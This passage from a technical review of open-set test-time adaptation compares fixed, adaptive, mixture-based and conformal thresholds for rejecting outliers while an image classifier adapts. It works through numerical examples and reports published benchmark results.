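The derivative is negative below this value and positive above it, so this is a minimum. The best threshold is about −0.10 with 10% outliers, 1 with 50% and 2.10 with 90%. With 10% or 90% outliers, a threshold of 1 gives an error of 15.9%, compared with 7.0% at the best threshold.

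The mix of inliers and outliers matters even more when the score is weak. If the means were only 1 apart, the score's AUROC would be about 76%, and the best threshold would be 0.5 + ln[π / (1 − π)], which moves twice as far for the same change in the mix. With 10% outliers, the best threshold would be −1.70. The filter would then accept about 96% of the outliers and make only slightly fewer errors than one that accepted everything.

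That result shows why minimising the number of errors can be the wrong aim for adaptation. It counts every error equally, although one accepted outlier may do more harm than one lost truck. If accepting an outlier is r times as costly as rejecting a known-class sample, the best threshold in the original example becomes

t = 1 + ½ ln[rπ / (1 − π)]

Gradient size is only a rough guide to harm, but taking r = 10, in line with the gradients that Cao and colleagues measured, raises the threshold by 1.15. With 10% outliers, it rises from −0.10 to about 1.05. To set the threshold, an operator would therefore need to know the outlier share, the shape of both score distributions and the relative harm of the errors, but can't measure any of these directly from an unlabelled stream.

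### Fixed entropy cut-offs

Many methods avoid this problem by fixing the threshold in advance. A common rule is to accept an input if the entropy of its prediction is below 0.4 log C, where C is the number of classes and log C is the largest possible entropy. The rule comes from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced EATA, a method designed for streams without outliers. EATA uses the rule to keep uncertain predictions out of the updates because such predictions are more likely to be wrong.

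They tested factors from 0.20 to 0.55 on ImageNet photographs with heavy Gaussian noise and got good results between 0.4 and 0.5. They attribute this to lower factors leaving too few samples to learn from and higher ones letting in samples with unreliable gradients. They chose 0.4 because it needed less computation than higher values, and used it for all their other experiments.

The rule worked well on the problem it was designed for. On the heavy noise, an entropy filter that also gave more weight to confident predictions reduced the error from Tent's 71.6% to 65.7%, while training on only 26,694 of the 50,000 images. With a milder version of the same noise, the filter accepted 37,943. The same threshold therefore accepted 76% of known-class images under the milder noise and 53% under the heavy noise, even though neither stream contained outliers.

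The rule can also accept very uncertain predictions. A prediction split evenly between m classes has an entropy of log m, so the rule accepts any even split over fewer than C^0.4 classes. With 10 classes, it accepts a two-way tie. With 100, it accepts a six-way tie, and with 1,000, a fifteen-way tie in which no class has a probability above 7%. That may be reasonable for a blurred dog that could belong to any of fifteen breeds, but it also means an outlier can easily pass.

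Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, tested how well fixed thresholds select correct predictions while Tent adapts the model. They measured precision (the share of accepted predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of correct predictions that the threshold accepts).

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
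|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of at least 0.9 | 63.7% | 99.0% |
| EATA's entropy cut-off | 60.0% | 99.9% |
| Confidence compared with the original model's | 85.5% | 96.9% |

A confidence threshold of 0.9 was the best of the five tested. Both fixed filters kept nearly every correct prediction, but only because they also accepted most of the wrong ones. The last row shows the rule that Lee, Das and colleagues propose instead. Precision here differs from purity because labeling a truck as a car lowers only precision.

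Part of the reason is that confidence becomes less informative as the model adapts. Lee, Das and colleagues ran Tent through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C 50 times without resetting it. Even though this run contained no outliers, the AUROC of confidence for telling correct predictions from wrong ones was only 58.29% by the end, so no threshold could separate the two well.

They also ran EATA itself for 50 rounds on streams where outliers made up half of each batch. On CIFAR-10-C, its error on known-class samples reached 82.05%, against 85.22% for Tent and 18.27% for the frozen model. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of small photographs with different outliers, EATA's final error was 63.47%, below Tent's 99.16% and the frozen model's 76.71%. On CIFAR-100-C, however, it did worse than Tent. EATA also skips redundant samples and limits how far important parameters can move, so the cut-off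 alone can't explain these results.

Li and Shelhamer provide a more direct test of the threshold. SAR is a method that applies a fixed entropy cut-off and then removes samples with unstable gradients. On an even mix of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, SAR's own cut-off rejected just 8.96% of outliers. They then took the entropies from SAR and searched for the threshold with the best average of known-class accuracy and outlier rejection. At that threshold it rejected 78.50% of outliers, although known-class accuracy fell from 81.94% to 66.08%. The average rose from 45.45% to 72.29%. Most of the failure to reject outliers therefore came from the cut-off, since the score could have supported a much better one. (They used SAR with batch normalisation, which its designers advise against.)

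Fixed thresholds can also be too strict. On the same stream, SoTTA's confidence filter rejected 68.02% of outliers but left known-class accuracy at 61.39%.

A threshold that suits one model may not suit another, even for the same classes. When Li and Shelhamer varied the entropy threshold on a model adapted with UniEnt, they found that raising it above a tenth of the maximum entropy lost more in outlier rejection than it gained in known-class accuracy. The usual threshold is four tenths of the maximum. They also found some support for choosing a threshold in advance. The thresholds they tuned on four types of corruption, including speckle noise and spatter, were the same ones they would have picked by tuning directly on the 15 test corruptions. A fixed threshold can therefore carry over to new kinds of corruption, at least if someone has labelled data to tune it on. Outliers always made up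 half the data in those tests, so the results don't show whether a threshold would carry over to a different proportion.

The effect of a fixed threshold also changes if the model that computes the score keeps updating. Lee, Lee and Lee applied the 0.4 log C rule to the entropies of the adapting model, which they trained to lower entropy on accepted samples and raise it on rejected ones. The filter was accurate for about 300 batches, then deteriorated. Training raised the entropy of known-class samples that the filter had wrongly rejected, which made it more likely to reject similar samples later.

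Lee, Lee and Lee then applied the same cut-off to entropies from a second copy of the model, whose weights were a slow-moving average of the adapting model's weights. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images mixed with house numbers, accuracy was 55.83% with this copy and 26.27% with the adapting model, while the frozen model had 53.25%. The stability of the score can evidently matter as much as the threshold. Their full method combined both copies, and in tests on CIFAR-10-C it outperformed the other methods at every entropy threshold they tried.

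### How well could a perfect threshold do?

In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues tested whether a perfectly chosen threshold would fix the problem. For the entropy and energy scores, they tried every possible threshold and used the true labels to pick the one that sorted the most samples correctly into known classes and outliers. The result is the best that any single threshold on that score can do, though an operator couldn't choose a threshold this way without the true labels.

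They compared it with two automatic ways of dividing the samples. K-means splits the scores into two groups so that each score is close to its group's average. A Gaussian mixture model fits two bell curves to the scores and assigns each sample to the curve more likely to have produced its score. The figures are percentages of samples sorted correctly.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
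|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entropy threshold | 75.98 | 70.15 | 59.90 | 67.08 |
| Best energy threshold | 75.43 | 68.79 | 60.54 | 65.42 |
| Gaussian mixture | 74.73 | 70.74 | 59.23 | 55.42 |
| K-means on entropy | 70.16 | 67.73 | 56.79 | 58.33 |
| K-means on energy | 73.92 | 65.86 | 56.78 | 55.00 |

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of outliers, because a filter that accepts every sample would score 90% on a stream with 10% outliers. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used batches of 100 known-class samples and 100 outliers, so random guessing would score 50%. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, the best entropy threshold scores only about ten points higher.

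If the filter accepts outliers at the same rate as it rejects known-class samples, then on an even mix its purity (the share of accepted samples that belong to known classes) equals the percentage it sorts correctly. About 24 of every 100 accepted samples would then be outliers on CIFAR-10-C, and about 40 on Tiny-ImageNet-C. With the same acceptance rates and only 10% outliers, purity on CIFAR-10-C would be about 97%, but roughly 74% of the rejected samples would belong to known classes. The examples that Zhao and colleagues show are consistent with known-class samples being wrongly rejected, since the filter often rejects badly corrupted known-class images as outliers.

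The ImageNet-C column is less reliable than the others. Its batches contain only 64 images, so the mix of 100 and 100 can't apply to it. All five of its percentages are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that they come from a sample of only about 240 images. A sample that small would give a standard error of about three points, and picking the best threshold on the same images would inflate the result. The energy score also separated the same pair of datasets poorly, with an AUROC of 49.63% for the frozen model and 55.89% after updating the batch statistics, so it seems unlikely that it could sort two thirds of an even mix correctly.

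On CIFAR-100-C, the mixture did slightly better than the best entropy threshold. This is possible because that threshold sets a ceiling only for methods that apply a single threshold to entropy. UniEnt's mixture uses energy according to Zhao and colleagues, but according to the original UniEnt paper it uses the cosine similarity between an image's features and the class prototypes. A different score could have a higher ceiling. A mixture refitted for each batch can also move its dividing line as the scores change, which a single threshold can't do.

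Better thresholds therefore have limited room to help on these benchmarks. On the two CIFAR datasets and Tiny-ImageNet-C, the mixture comes within about 1.3 points of the best entropy threshold, but even that threshold sorts 24% to 40% of samples wrongly. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also found that the entropies of known-class samples and outliers overlap, so it used distances from class prototypes, which separated the two groups more clearly. Zhao and colleagues address the same limit with ROSETTA, a method that changes the training loss so that sorting errors do less harm.

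### Are a few accurate labels better than many rough ones?

Some errors will always get through, so it matters how many an update can tolerate. This is difficult to study in real streams because a stricter filter changes both the accuracy of the pseudo-labels and the number of samples left to train on. Schlachter, Fuss and Yang (2025), in *Analysis of Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation*, set the accuracy and the number of samples by hand to separate their effects.

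The model was a ResNet-50 trained on computer-generated pictures of objects and adapted to real photographs. In the open-set test, it had been trained on six classes, including some vehicles and animals, and the stream also contained six classes that were not in its training data. Another test had three unknown classes, and a third had none. The model processed each batch of 64 images only once.

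The procedure for making the pseudo-labels had three steps:

1. They ran the original model on the images and divided each prediction's entropy by its maximum, which gives a number from 0 to 1. A value near 0 suggests a known class and a value near 1 suggests an outlier. To use, say, 40% of the images, they took the 40% whose values were closest to either end.
2. To make, say, 70% of the labels accurate, they gave true labels to the 70% of selected images with the most extreme values. For outliers, the true label was "unknown".
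3. They gave the remaining images plausible wrong labels. An outlier got the known class that the model thought most likely. A known-class image got the most likely wrong class, or "unknown" if the probability of that class was too low.

Schlachter and colleagues trained with two kinds of loss. Cross-entropy pushes the model's output directly towards the pseudo-label. For samples labelled "unknown", the target assigns equal probability to each known class. The contrastive loss works on the features, drawing images with the same label together and pushing different classes apart. They combined the contrastive loss with a term that separates the entropies of known-class samples and outliers.

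Schlachter and colleagues report an H-score, which works like AccH. Without adaptation, the model's H-score was 31.7% in the open-set test and 26.9% in the test with three unknown classes. In the test with no unknown classes, its accuracy was 17.1%. The best existing method for this setting reached 59.9%, 60.3% and 41.2% on the same three tests. Cross-entropy with perfect labels for every image reached about 77%, 82.5% and 91.9%, so better pseudo-labels could still improve results a great deal.

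The contrastive loss tolerated far more wrong labels than cross-entropy did. It improved on the unadapted model with labels that were only 30% accurate, as long as it used at least 40% of the images. Cross-entropy needed labels that were about 70% accurate, and in the open-set test that accuracy was enough only if it used at least 70% of the images. With less accurate labels, cross-entropy made the model classify nearly every image as unknown. Schlachter and colleagues rejected any prediction whose entropy was above half the maximum, so a different cut-off might have prevented some of this collapse.

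They conclude that accuracy matters more than quantity and recommend using fewer, more confident pseudo-labels. Their open-set results support this for cross-entropy but not for the contrastive loss. Each successive row of the table has fewer images but more accurate labels, as might happen when someone tightens a real filter's threshold.

| Images used | Label accuracy | H-score, contrastive | H-score, cross-entropy |
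|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 62.6 | 19.9 |
| 70% | 70% | 61.1 | 32.0 |
| 50% | 80% | 64.0 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 90% | 60.0 | 57.3 |
| 10% | 100% | 54.7 | 62.1 |

With cross-entropy, each move to fewer but more accurate labels improves the result. With the contrastive loss, the first four rows differ by only four points, and using every image with 60% accurate labels works better than using a tenth of them with perfect labels. At 60% accuracy, using all the images instead of a tenth raised the contrastive H-score from 40.6% to 62.6%, a larger gain than came from then correcting every label.

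This exception may be narrow. With three unknown classes instead of six, the contrastive loss scored 58.2% using the top tenth of images with perfect labels, and 53.4% using all images with 60% accurate labels. With no unknown classes, preferring accuracy was clearly better for both losses. The cross-entropy results are probably more relevant to the methods in the earlier sections, which mostly use entropy minimisation or hard pseudo-labels, because those methods also act directly on the model's output.

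The test without unknown classes also measures the harm from false rejections, which is rarely measured. When trained with the contrastive loss on all images, with 50% of the labels correct, the model reached 19.0% accuracy. When Schlachter and colleagues repeated the run but replaced the false "unknown" labels with wrong known classes, accuracy rose to 41.4%, even though the number of wrong labels was the same. On a stream with no outliers, labeling a truck as unknown was therefore much more harmful than labeling it as a car.

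The 70% figure is for label accuracy, so it shouldn't be read as a target for purity. In this study an outlier labelled "unknown" counts as correct, so a selection could be half outliers and still have perfect labels. An ordinary filter has no "unknown" label for the samples it accepts, so every outlier it accepts is mislabelled. Its label accuracy is the purity multiplied by the model's accuracy on the accepted known-class samples. If purity is 84%, as in the worked example with an even mix, and the model classifies 75% of the accepted known-class samples correctly, only 63% of the pseudo-labels are right.

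The simulation also holds label accuracy constant throughout each run. In a real stream, good updates tend to improve the next pseudo-labels, while bad ones can start the feedback loop that made Tent fail. A method that starts slightly above 70% could therefore improve or fall below it, depending on its first few hundred updates.

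## How do adaptive thresholds find the cut, and when do they fail?

An adaptive threshold method uses recent scores from the stream to set the cutoff for accepting inputs. Nobody has to choose the cutoff in advance, but the method has to assume something about how the scores are distributed. The most common rule assumes they form two groups, with outliers in the lower one.

### Choosing the cut with the least spread

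Li and colleagues proposed this rule in 2023, after finding two peaks in the scores of a noisy stream. With their prototype-distance score reversed, so that outliers score low, the rule has four steps:

1. Score the new images and add the results to a record of the latest 512 scores.
2. Try every cut τ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each cut divides the record into scores above τ and scores at or below it.
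3. Compute the variance within each group and add the two variances.
4. Use the cut with the smallest sum as the threshold.

The quantity to minimise is

V(τ) = (1/N₊) Σ (sᵢ − m₊)² + (1/N₋) Σ (sᵢ − m₋)²

where the first sum runs over the N₊ scores above the cut, whose mean is m₊, and the second over the N₋ scores at or below it, whose mean is m₋.

Suppose the record holds ten scores: 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. These are the three best places to cut.

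| Cut between | Variance below | Variance above | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.35 | 0.0017 | 0.0235 | 0.0251 |
| 0.35 and 0.60 | 0.0031 | 0.0073 | 0.0104 |
| 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.0194 | 0.0050 | 0.0244 |

The rule puts the cut in the wide gap, as a person would. But all 25 cuts from 0.35 to 0.59 divide the scores in the same way, so they tie. A program that keeps the first would accept a new image scoring 0.45, and one that keeps the last would reject it. With 512 scores, such wide gaps should be rarer.

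### Should the larger group count for more?

The formula closely resembles Otsu's method, a technique from 1979 for separating dark pixels from light ones. Otsu's method also minimises the spread within two groups, but it weights each variance by the group's share of the scores:

W(τ) = (N₊/N) · variance above + (N₋/N) · variance below

Both formulas choose the same gap on the ten scores above, but they can disagree when one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose one outlier scores 0.20 and nine known-class samples score from 0.45 to 0.85 in steps of 0.05.

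| Rejected scores | Unweighted sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 only | 0.0167 | 0.0150 |
| 0.20, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.0254 | 0.0116 |

The unweighted formula rejects only the outlier, because a group with a single member has no variance. Otsu's method also rejects three known-class samples. The unweighted formula does worse in an example below, though. The papers by Li and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Sreenivas and Biswas all print the unweighted formula. Anyone who reuses their code should check which version it computes, since a standard Otsu routine would give different thresholds.

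### The same rule with other scores

The rule needs only a list of numbers, so later papers could use a different score. Cao and colleagues had no training prototypes for CLIP, so they applied the rule to the MCM score, again with a queue of 512. Sreenivas and Biswas applied it to the highest cosine similarity between the image and the class texts, before any softmax. A step of 0.01 would be coarse for that score, because in the earlier example the best class had a similarity of 0.28 and the others 0.20, so only eight steps separate a clear match from a poor one. Sorting the scores and trying a threshold in each gap between neighbours would avoid this problem.

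Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs*, use a score that compares the image with extra words as well as the class names. These negative labels come from a large vocabulary and are unlike any known class. For a vehicle classifier, they might include "bird" and "leaf". The score is the share of the softmax that goes to the known classes:

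S = Σ(known) exp(sₖ/τ) / [Σ(known) exp(sₖ/τ) + Σ(negative) exp(sⱼ/τ)]

Here τ is again the softmax temperature, and s is the similarity between the image and a text. A picture of a flamingo that matches "bird" much better than "truck" gets a score near 0, while a clear picture of a truck gets a score near 1. A rule that looks for two groups works best when the scores bunch at these two ends. Zhu and colleagues use a queue of 1,000.

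### Fitting two bell curves

UniEnt, the method from *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, instead fits a Gaussian mixture to the scores, with one bell curve for known classes and one for outliers. Each curve has its own mean, standard deviation and share of the stream. A sample's score is its similarity to the class prototypes, computed with the original model and rescaled to between 0 and 1.

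The expectation-maximisation algorithm finds the two curves by alternating between two steps. Given a guess at the curves, it computes the probability that each score came from the known-class curve. It then re-estimates the mean, standard deviation and share of each curve, counting every score in proportion to those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The probability for a score s is

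r(s) = w·N(s; μ₁, σ₁) / [w·N(s; μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − w)·N(s; μ₀, σ₀)]

where N is the height of a bell curve, w is the known-class share, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the known-class and outlier curves. UniEnt accepts an image if r is at least 0.5.

For the first ten scores above, the upper group has a mean of 0.725, a standard deviation of 0.085 and a share of 0.6. The lower group has a mean of 0.275, a standard deviation of 0.056 and a share of 0.4. A new score of 0.45 has a 42% probability of belonging to a known class, so UniEnt rejects it. Under the variance rule, that case depended on how a tie was broken. A variant called UniEnt+ uses r as a weight instead of making a yes-or-no decision, which reduces the effect of borderline mistakes.

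The mixture has an advantage in principle because it estimates how common outliers are and how widely each group's scores spread. If the curves fit, cutting at r = 0.5 gives the fewest errors. But the mixture has five numbers to estimate, and it can give strange results when one curve is much wider than the other. Suppose known-class scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.03, while outlier scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If the two groups are equally common, the mixture classifies an image scoring 0.95 as an outlier, because the wide curve is higher than the narrow one that far from both means. It would therefore reject an image that strongly resembles a known class, such as a truck.

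### A threshold for each class

Some classes naturally get better scores than others. If motorcycles are harder to recognise than trucks, a single threshold may reject most of the motorcycles. Rafi, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Learning from Unknown for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore compute a separate energy threshold for each class c:

τ_c = μ_c + βσ_c

Here μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the energies for class c, and β is a setting. The true class is unknown, so c is the class the model predicts. Outliers should have higher energy, so an energy above τ_c suggests an outlier.

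Suppose truck energies have a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 1.5, motorcycle energies have a mean of −9 and a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1. The thresholds are −10.5 for trucks and −8 for motorcycles. An image with an energy of −9.5 is suspicious if the model calls it a truck and ordinary if the model calls it a motorcycle. Rafi and colleagues then turn the distance from the class mean into a training weight:

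w = exp[−γ(E − μ_c)/σ_c]

With γ = 1, the image gets a weight of 0.19 as a truck and 1.65 as a motorcycle, so even the suspicious truck case contributes a little.

Because this rule doesn't look for two groups, it flags some samples even on a clean stream. If a class's energies follow a bell curve, it flags about 16% of that class with β = 1 and about 2% with β = 2. The rule also has a problem when outliers are present, because μ_c and σ_c should describe only known-class samples. Suppose outlier energies average two standard deviations above known-class ones and have the same spread. With β = 1 and clean statistics, the threshold lets through 16% of the outliers. If half of the samples used to compute the statistics are outliers, the mean and standard deviation both rise, and the threshold lets through 66%. Estimating statistics per class also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 classes, a queue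 of 512 holds about one score for every two classes.

On corrupted CIFAR-10, Rafi and colleagues report an FPR95 of 9.43%, compared with 13.10% for UniEnt+. This difference is weak evidence about how well the adaptive thresholds work, because FPR95 evaluates the score at its own threshold, and the full method also refines its pseudo-labels and weights samples by their similarity to prototypes.

### Do adaptive thresholds beat fixed ones?

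Four papers compare fixed and adaptive thresholds. Li and colleagues tried fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and found none that beat the adaptive one. Cao and colleagues tried the same range on six known-class datasets, each with four kinds of outlier, and averaged the results. The adaptive threshold had a higher AccH than every fixed one for frozen CLIP, SoTTA and their own noise detector. For Tent and TPT, it only matched the best fixed threshold. They attribute this to outliers damaging those classifiers.

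Zhu and colleagues found on ImageNet that the adaptive threshold nearly matched the best fixed one. This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' result, because their comparison used the same fixed threshold for birds, cars, food and pets, while the adaptive one could take a different value for each. On a single dataset, someone with labels can search for the best fixed value, and the adaptive threshold can at best come close to it. Its advantage is that it needs no search. In Zhu and colleagues' ablation, adding the adaptive threshold to the rest of their method raised AccH modestly, from 76.82% to 78.00%.

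Sreenivas and Biswas report much larger differences. They ran ROSITA, their adaptation method for CLIP, with three ways of separating known-class samples from outliers, which were handwritten digits. The figures are AccH, and the fixed column shows the best of three sets of softmax-confidence thresholds.

| Known classes | Fixed | Variance cut | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 43.44 | 84.17 | 83.56 |
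| CIFAR-100-C | 37.41 | 57.34 | 55.37 |
| ImageNet-C | 1.91 | 48.53 | 48.33 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 80.29 | 83.53 | 83.32 |
| VisDA (photographs of 12 object types) | 88.49 | 90.64 | 90.97 |

The comparison is unfair to fixed thresholds because the fixed versions use softmax confidence, while the adaptive ones use raw similarity. With 1,000 classes, the softmax confidence of a corrupted image may rarely reach 0.5, which would explain the collapse on ImageNet-C. Still, no single setting was best on every dataset. The thresholds that gave 88.49% on VisDA gave 77.12% on ImageNet-R. A slightly lower set did better on ImageNet-R but scored only 50.87% on VisDA.

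The variance cut and the mixture differ by less than two points with ROSITA. When Sreenivas and Biswas used UniEnt's training loss instead, the mixture outperformed the variance cut on all five datasets, by 1.8 to 8.7 points. A threshold that works with one training method may therefore be a poor choice for another.

These wins are also limited evidence because most of the comparisons used evenly mixed streams, which suit the variance rule best.

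### What happens when there are no outliers?

The variance rule always produces two groups, even when only one exists. To see where it cuts, imagine raising the threshold slightly in Otsu's version. The scores just at the threshold move from the upper group to the lower one. Each stops contributing (τ − m₊)² to the total spread and starts contributing (τ − m₋)². (The group means shift too, but since a mean already minimises the squared distances, a tiny shift has no first-order effect.) At the best cut these two quantities are equal, so

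τ = (m₊ + m₋) / 2

The threshold lies halfway between the means of the two groups it creates. Suppose every score comes from a known class and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A cut at μ creates groups with means μ − 0.80σ and μ + 0.80σ, whose midpoint is μ. The rule therefore rejects half of the stream even though it contains no outliers. The unweighted formula also cuts at μ.

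Splitting even a single bell curve in half reduces the variance within groups by 64%, so a large reduction is no evidence that two groups exist.

Cao and colleagues measured the resulting drop in AccS by running frozen CLIP with the variance rule on streams with and without outliers. The last column gives AccS for the same frozen classifier with their trained noise detector, which works on clean streams because injected Gaussian noise supplies an artificial second group.

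| Known classes | Variance cut, half outliers | Variance cut, no outliers | Trained detector, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.64 | 77.96 | 89.16 |
| Food | 80.62 | 72.93 | 86.21 |
| Pets | 79.53 | 70.17 | 84.91 |
| ImageNet | 53.38 | 47.68 | 63.96 |
| Cars | 52.65 | 39.02 | 58.53 |

The classifier is the same in all three columns, so the differences come from rejections. On clean streams, frozen CLIP must be able to classify at least 63.96% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 47.68% were counted as correct. The variance cut therefore rejected at least a quarter of the photographs that CLIP would have classified correctly, and at least a third for cars.

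These losses are smaller than half, for two likely reasons. CLIP would often have misclassified the images with the lowest scores, so rejecting them doesn't reduce accuracy. The scores may also be asymmetric. If most are near the top, with a long tail below, the halfway condition puts the cut in the tail. For an exponential tail, Otsu's version rejects about 20% of the images. The unweighted formula rejects nearly all of them, because the lower group has the same variance wherever the cut falls, so the sum of the variances is smallest when the upper group is almost empty.

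Sreenivas and Biswas list as a limitation that they did not test on a clean stream, meaning one without outliers. Zhu and colleagues did, and report that adding the adaptive threshold raises accuracy on ImageNet from 70.81% to 71.14%. But their figure for plain CLIP on that stream is 66.62%, far above the 47.68% that Cao and colleagues measured with the variance cut. Zhu and colleagues' clean-stream accuracies probably ignore rejections, in which case we can't tell from them whether the threshold rejected any clean images.

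A Gaussian mixture is also unreliable on a clean stream. When the scores form a single bell curve, two Gaussians can fit it in many ways, including with two identical curves, so the result depends on where the algorithm starts. UniEnt's rescaling makes this worse if it is done batch by batch, because the lowest score becomes 0 even in a batch containing only trucks. UniEnt's test batches always contain equal numbers of known-class samples and outliers, so its results don't show how well it works on a clean stream.

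### Why the threshold moves the wrong way

A clean stream is the extreme case of unequal groups. In the earlier example with normal scores, known-class scores had a mean of 2 and outlier scores a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the threshold that gives the fewest errors with the threshold from Otsu's method.

| Outliers | Best threshold | Otsu threshold | Known-class samples rejected | Outliers accepted | Total error (best possible) |
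|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | 1.66 | 37% | 5% | 34% (7%) |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 16% (16%) |
| 90% | 2.10 | 0.34 | 5% | 37% | 34% (7%) |

Otsu's threshold falls as outliers become more common, when it should rise. The larger group contributes more of the spread that Otsu's method tries to reduce, so the cut moves into that group. At 90% outliers, only about 22% of the accepted samples belong to known classes. The unweighted formula is even worse with 10% outliers, where it cuts at about 1.9 and rejects 46% of the known-class samples.

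Cao and colleagues' results for frozen CLIP on ImageNet are consistent with this prediction. As the share of outliers rose from 25% to 50% and 75%, AccS rose from 51.00% to 53.38% and 55.64%, and the share of outliers rejected fell from 84.72% to 82.38% and 79.64%. The model never changed, so the threshold must have dropped. The changes are much smaller than in the example, perhaps because real scores aren't normally distributed.

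A better score helps unless outliers are rare. With the means 4 apart instead of 2, the AUROC is 99.8%, and Otsu's method rejects about 5% of known-class samples when outliers make up 10% of the stream, but 27% when they make up 5%. When the share of outliers is low enough, splitting the trucks into two groups reduces the spread more than separating them from the flamingos does. Since outliers on a real road would be rarer than that, this may be the most serious weakness for ordinary use.

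Li and colleagues' tests fit this pattern. They varied the ratio of outliers to known-class samples from 0.2 to 1. With random noise as the outliers, which is easy to separate, their full method's AccH stayed between 90.83% and 91.80%. With corrupted CIFAR-100 images, which overlap heavily with the known classes, AccH was 79.04% at a ratio of 1 and 69.15% at 0.2. They conclude that the method isn't sensitive to the ratio, which is right for four of their five outlier types. Zhu and colleagues' negative-label score also separates the groups well, and their AccH fell only from 78.00% to 76.87% as the noise rate rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

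### Overlapping scores and extra groups

Even when the two groups are the same size, the halfway condition doesn't account for which group's scores are more spread out. Sreenivas and Biswas mixed snow-corrupted CIFAR-10 images with handwritten digits. Frozen CLIP with the variance cut rejected 99.77% of the digits, but its AccS was only 60.82%. Digits look alike, so their scores probably bunch together, while the snowy images' scores spread out and partly overlap with the digits' scores. A lower threshold might have recovered many more known-class images while letting through a few digits.

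Sometimes the scores split most clearly between easy and hard images rather than between known classes and outliers. Suppose half of the frames show trucks in clear weather with scores near 0.9, a quarter show trucks in fog with scores near 0.6, and a quarter show outliers with scores near 0.5. Both formulas put the threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 because that gap is the widest, so the filter rejects every truck in fog along with the outliers.

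Li and colleagues ran a similar test, mixing three corruptions (snow, low contrast and glass blur) with three kinds of outlier. Before training, the two peaks in the scores were much less distinct. After their full method adapted the model, the peaks separated, and AccH was 88.88%, against 74.11% for the frozen model with the same detector. Adaptation can evidently improve the scores that the threshold relies on, if early mistakes don't do too much harm.

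### Old scores in the queue

The threshold is computed from a queue of recent scores, so it lags behind sudden changes. At 30 frames a second, 512 scores cover about 17 seconds. If fog lowers all scores by one standard deviation in the even mix above, the old threshold of 1 rejects half of the known-class samples until new scores replace the old ones. If a leaf covers the lens for 20 seconds, the queue fills with outliers. The rule splits them as it would split a clean stream, so it accepts about half of them, and every accepted sample is an outlier.

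The lag did little harm in one test with frequent changes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 mixed with digits, Sreenivas and Biswas report an AccH of 61.41% for frozen CLIP when the corruption changed every 100 images, and 63.30% when it changed every 1,000. Outliers arrived throughout, so the test didn't measure the effect of long stretches of only outliers.

A shorter queue reacts faster but is more likely to miss one of the groups. If 1% of inputs are outliers and arrive at random, a queue of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none. A queue of 512 almost always contains some, but usually only about five, too few to shift the cut. Queue length hardly matters on evenly mixed, shuffled streams. Cao and colleagues tried queues from 64 to 1,024 with their noise detector on CIFAR-10, and AccH stayed between 92.99% and 93.34%.

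If the model that computes the scores is also adapting, the queue mixes scores from different versions of it. A queue of 512 holds scores from eight versions if the model updates after every batch of 64, and from up to 512 versions if it updates after every image. If training has been raising the scores of outliers, as Cao and colleagues found with Tent, the older scores in the queue make the threshold too low for the current model. UniEnt avoids this by computing its score with the original model.

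Drift can also help. With ROSITA, the scores of known-class samples and digits overlapped heavily for roughly the first 2,500 images, and the threshold rejected many known-class samples. As training separated the two groups' scores, the threshold moved with them, which a threshold fixed at the start couldn't have done, and AccS rose.

### What would a guaranteed error rate require?

None of these rules guarantees a limit on its error rate. With labelled examples, conformal prediction can limit how often known-class samples are wrongly rejected. It scores n known-class samples that the model hasn't trained on and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score. If a new known-class sample comes from the same source as these examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the probability that it falls below the threshold is at most k/(n + 1). With 999 examples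 and k = 50, the filter wrongly rejects at most 5% of known-class samples on average, regardless of how the scores are distributed or how many outliers the stream contains.

This works on a clean stream, where the variance rule fails, but only if the examples resemble the stream. They usually don't, which is why test-time adaptation exists. Suppose known-class scores are normally distributed and the threshold rejects exactly 5% of them in clear weather. If fog lowers those scores by one standard deviation, the same threshold rejects 26%. The guarantee also applies only to the model that scored the examples, so an operator who updates the model has to keep the example images and rescore them.

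If someone can label some known-class samples as the stream runs, a correction to the threshold removes the need for stable conditions. After each labelled sample, the correction lowers the threshold by η(1 − α) if the filter rejected the sample and raises it by ηα if the filter accepted it, where α is the target rate of false rejections and η is a step size. For scores between 0 and 1, the threshold stays within η of that range, because below 0 the filter accepts everything and above 1 it rejects everything. Adding up the steps shows that after T labelled samples the actual rate of false rejections differs from α by at most (1 + η)/(ηT). With η = 0.01 and 10,000 labels, that is about one percentage point, even if the weather changes throughout.

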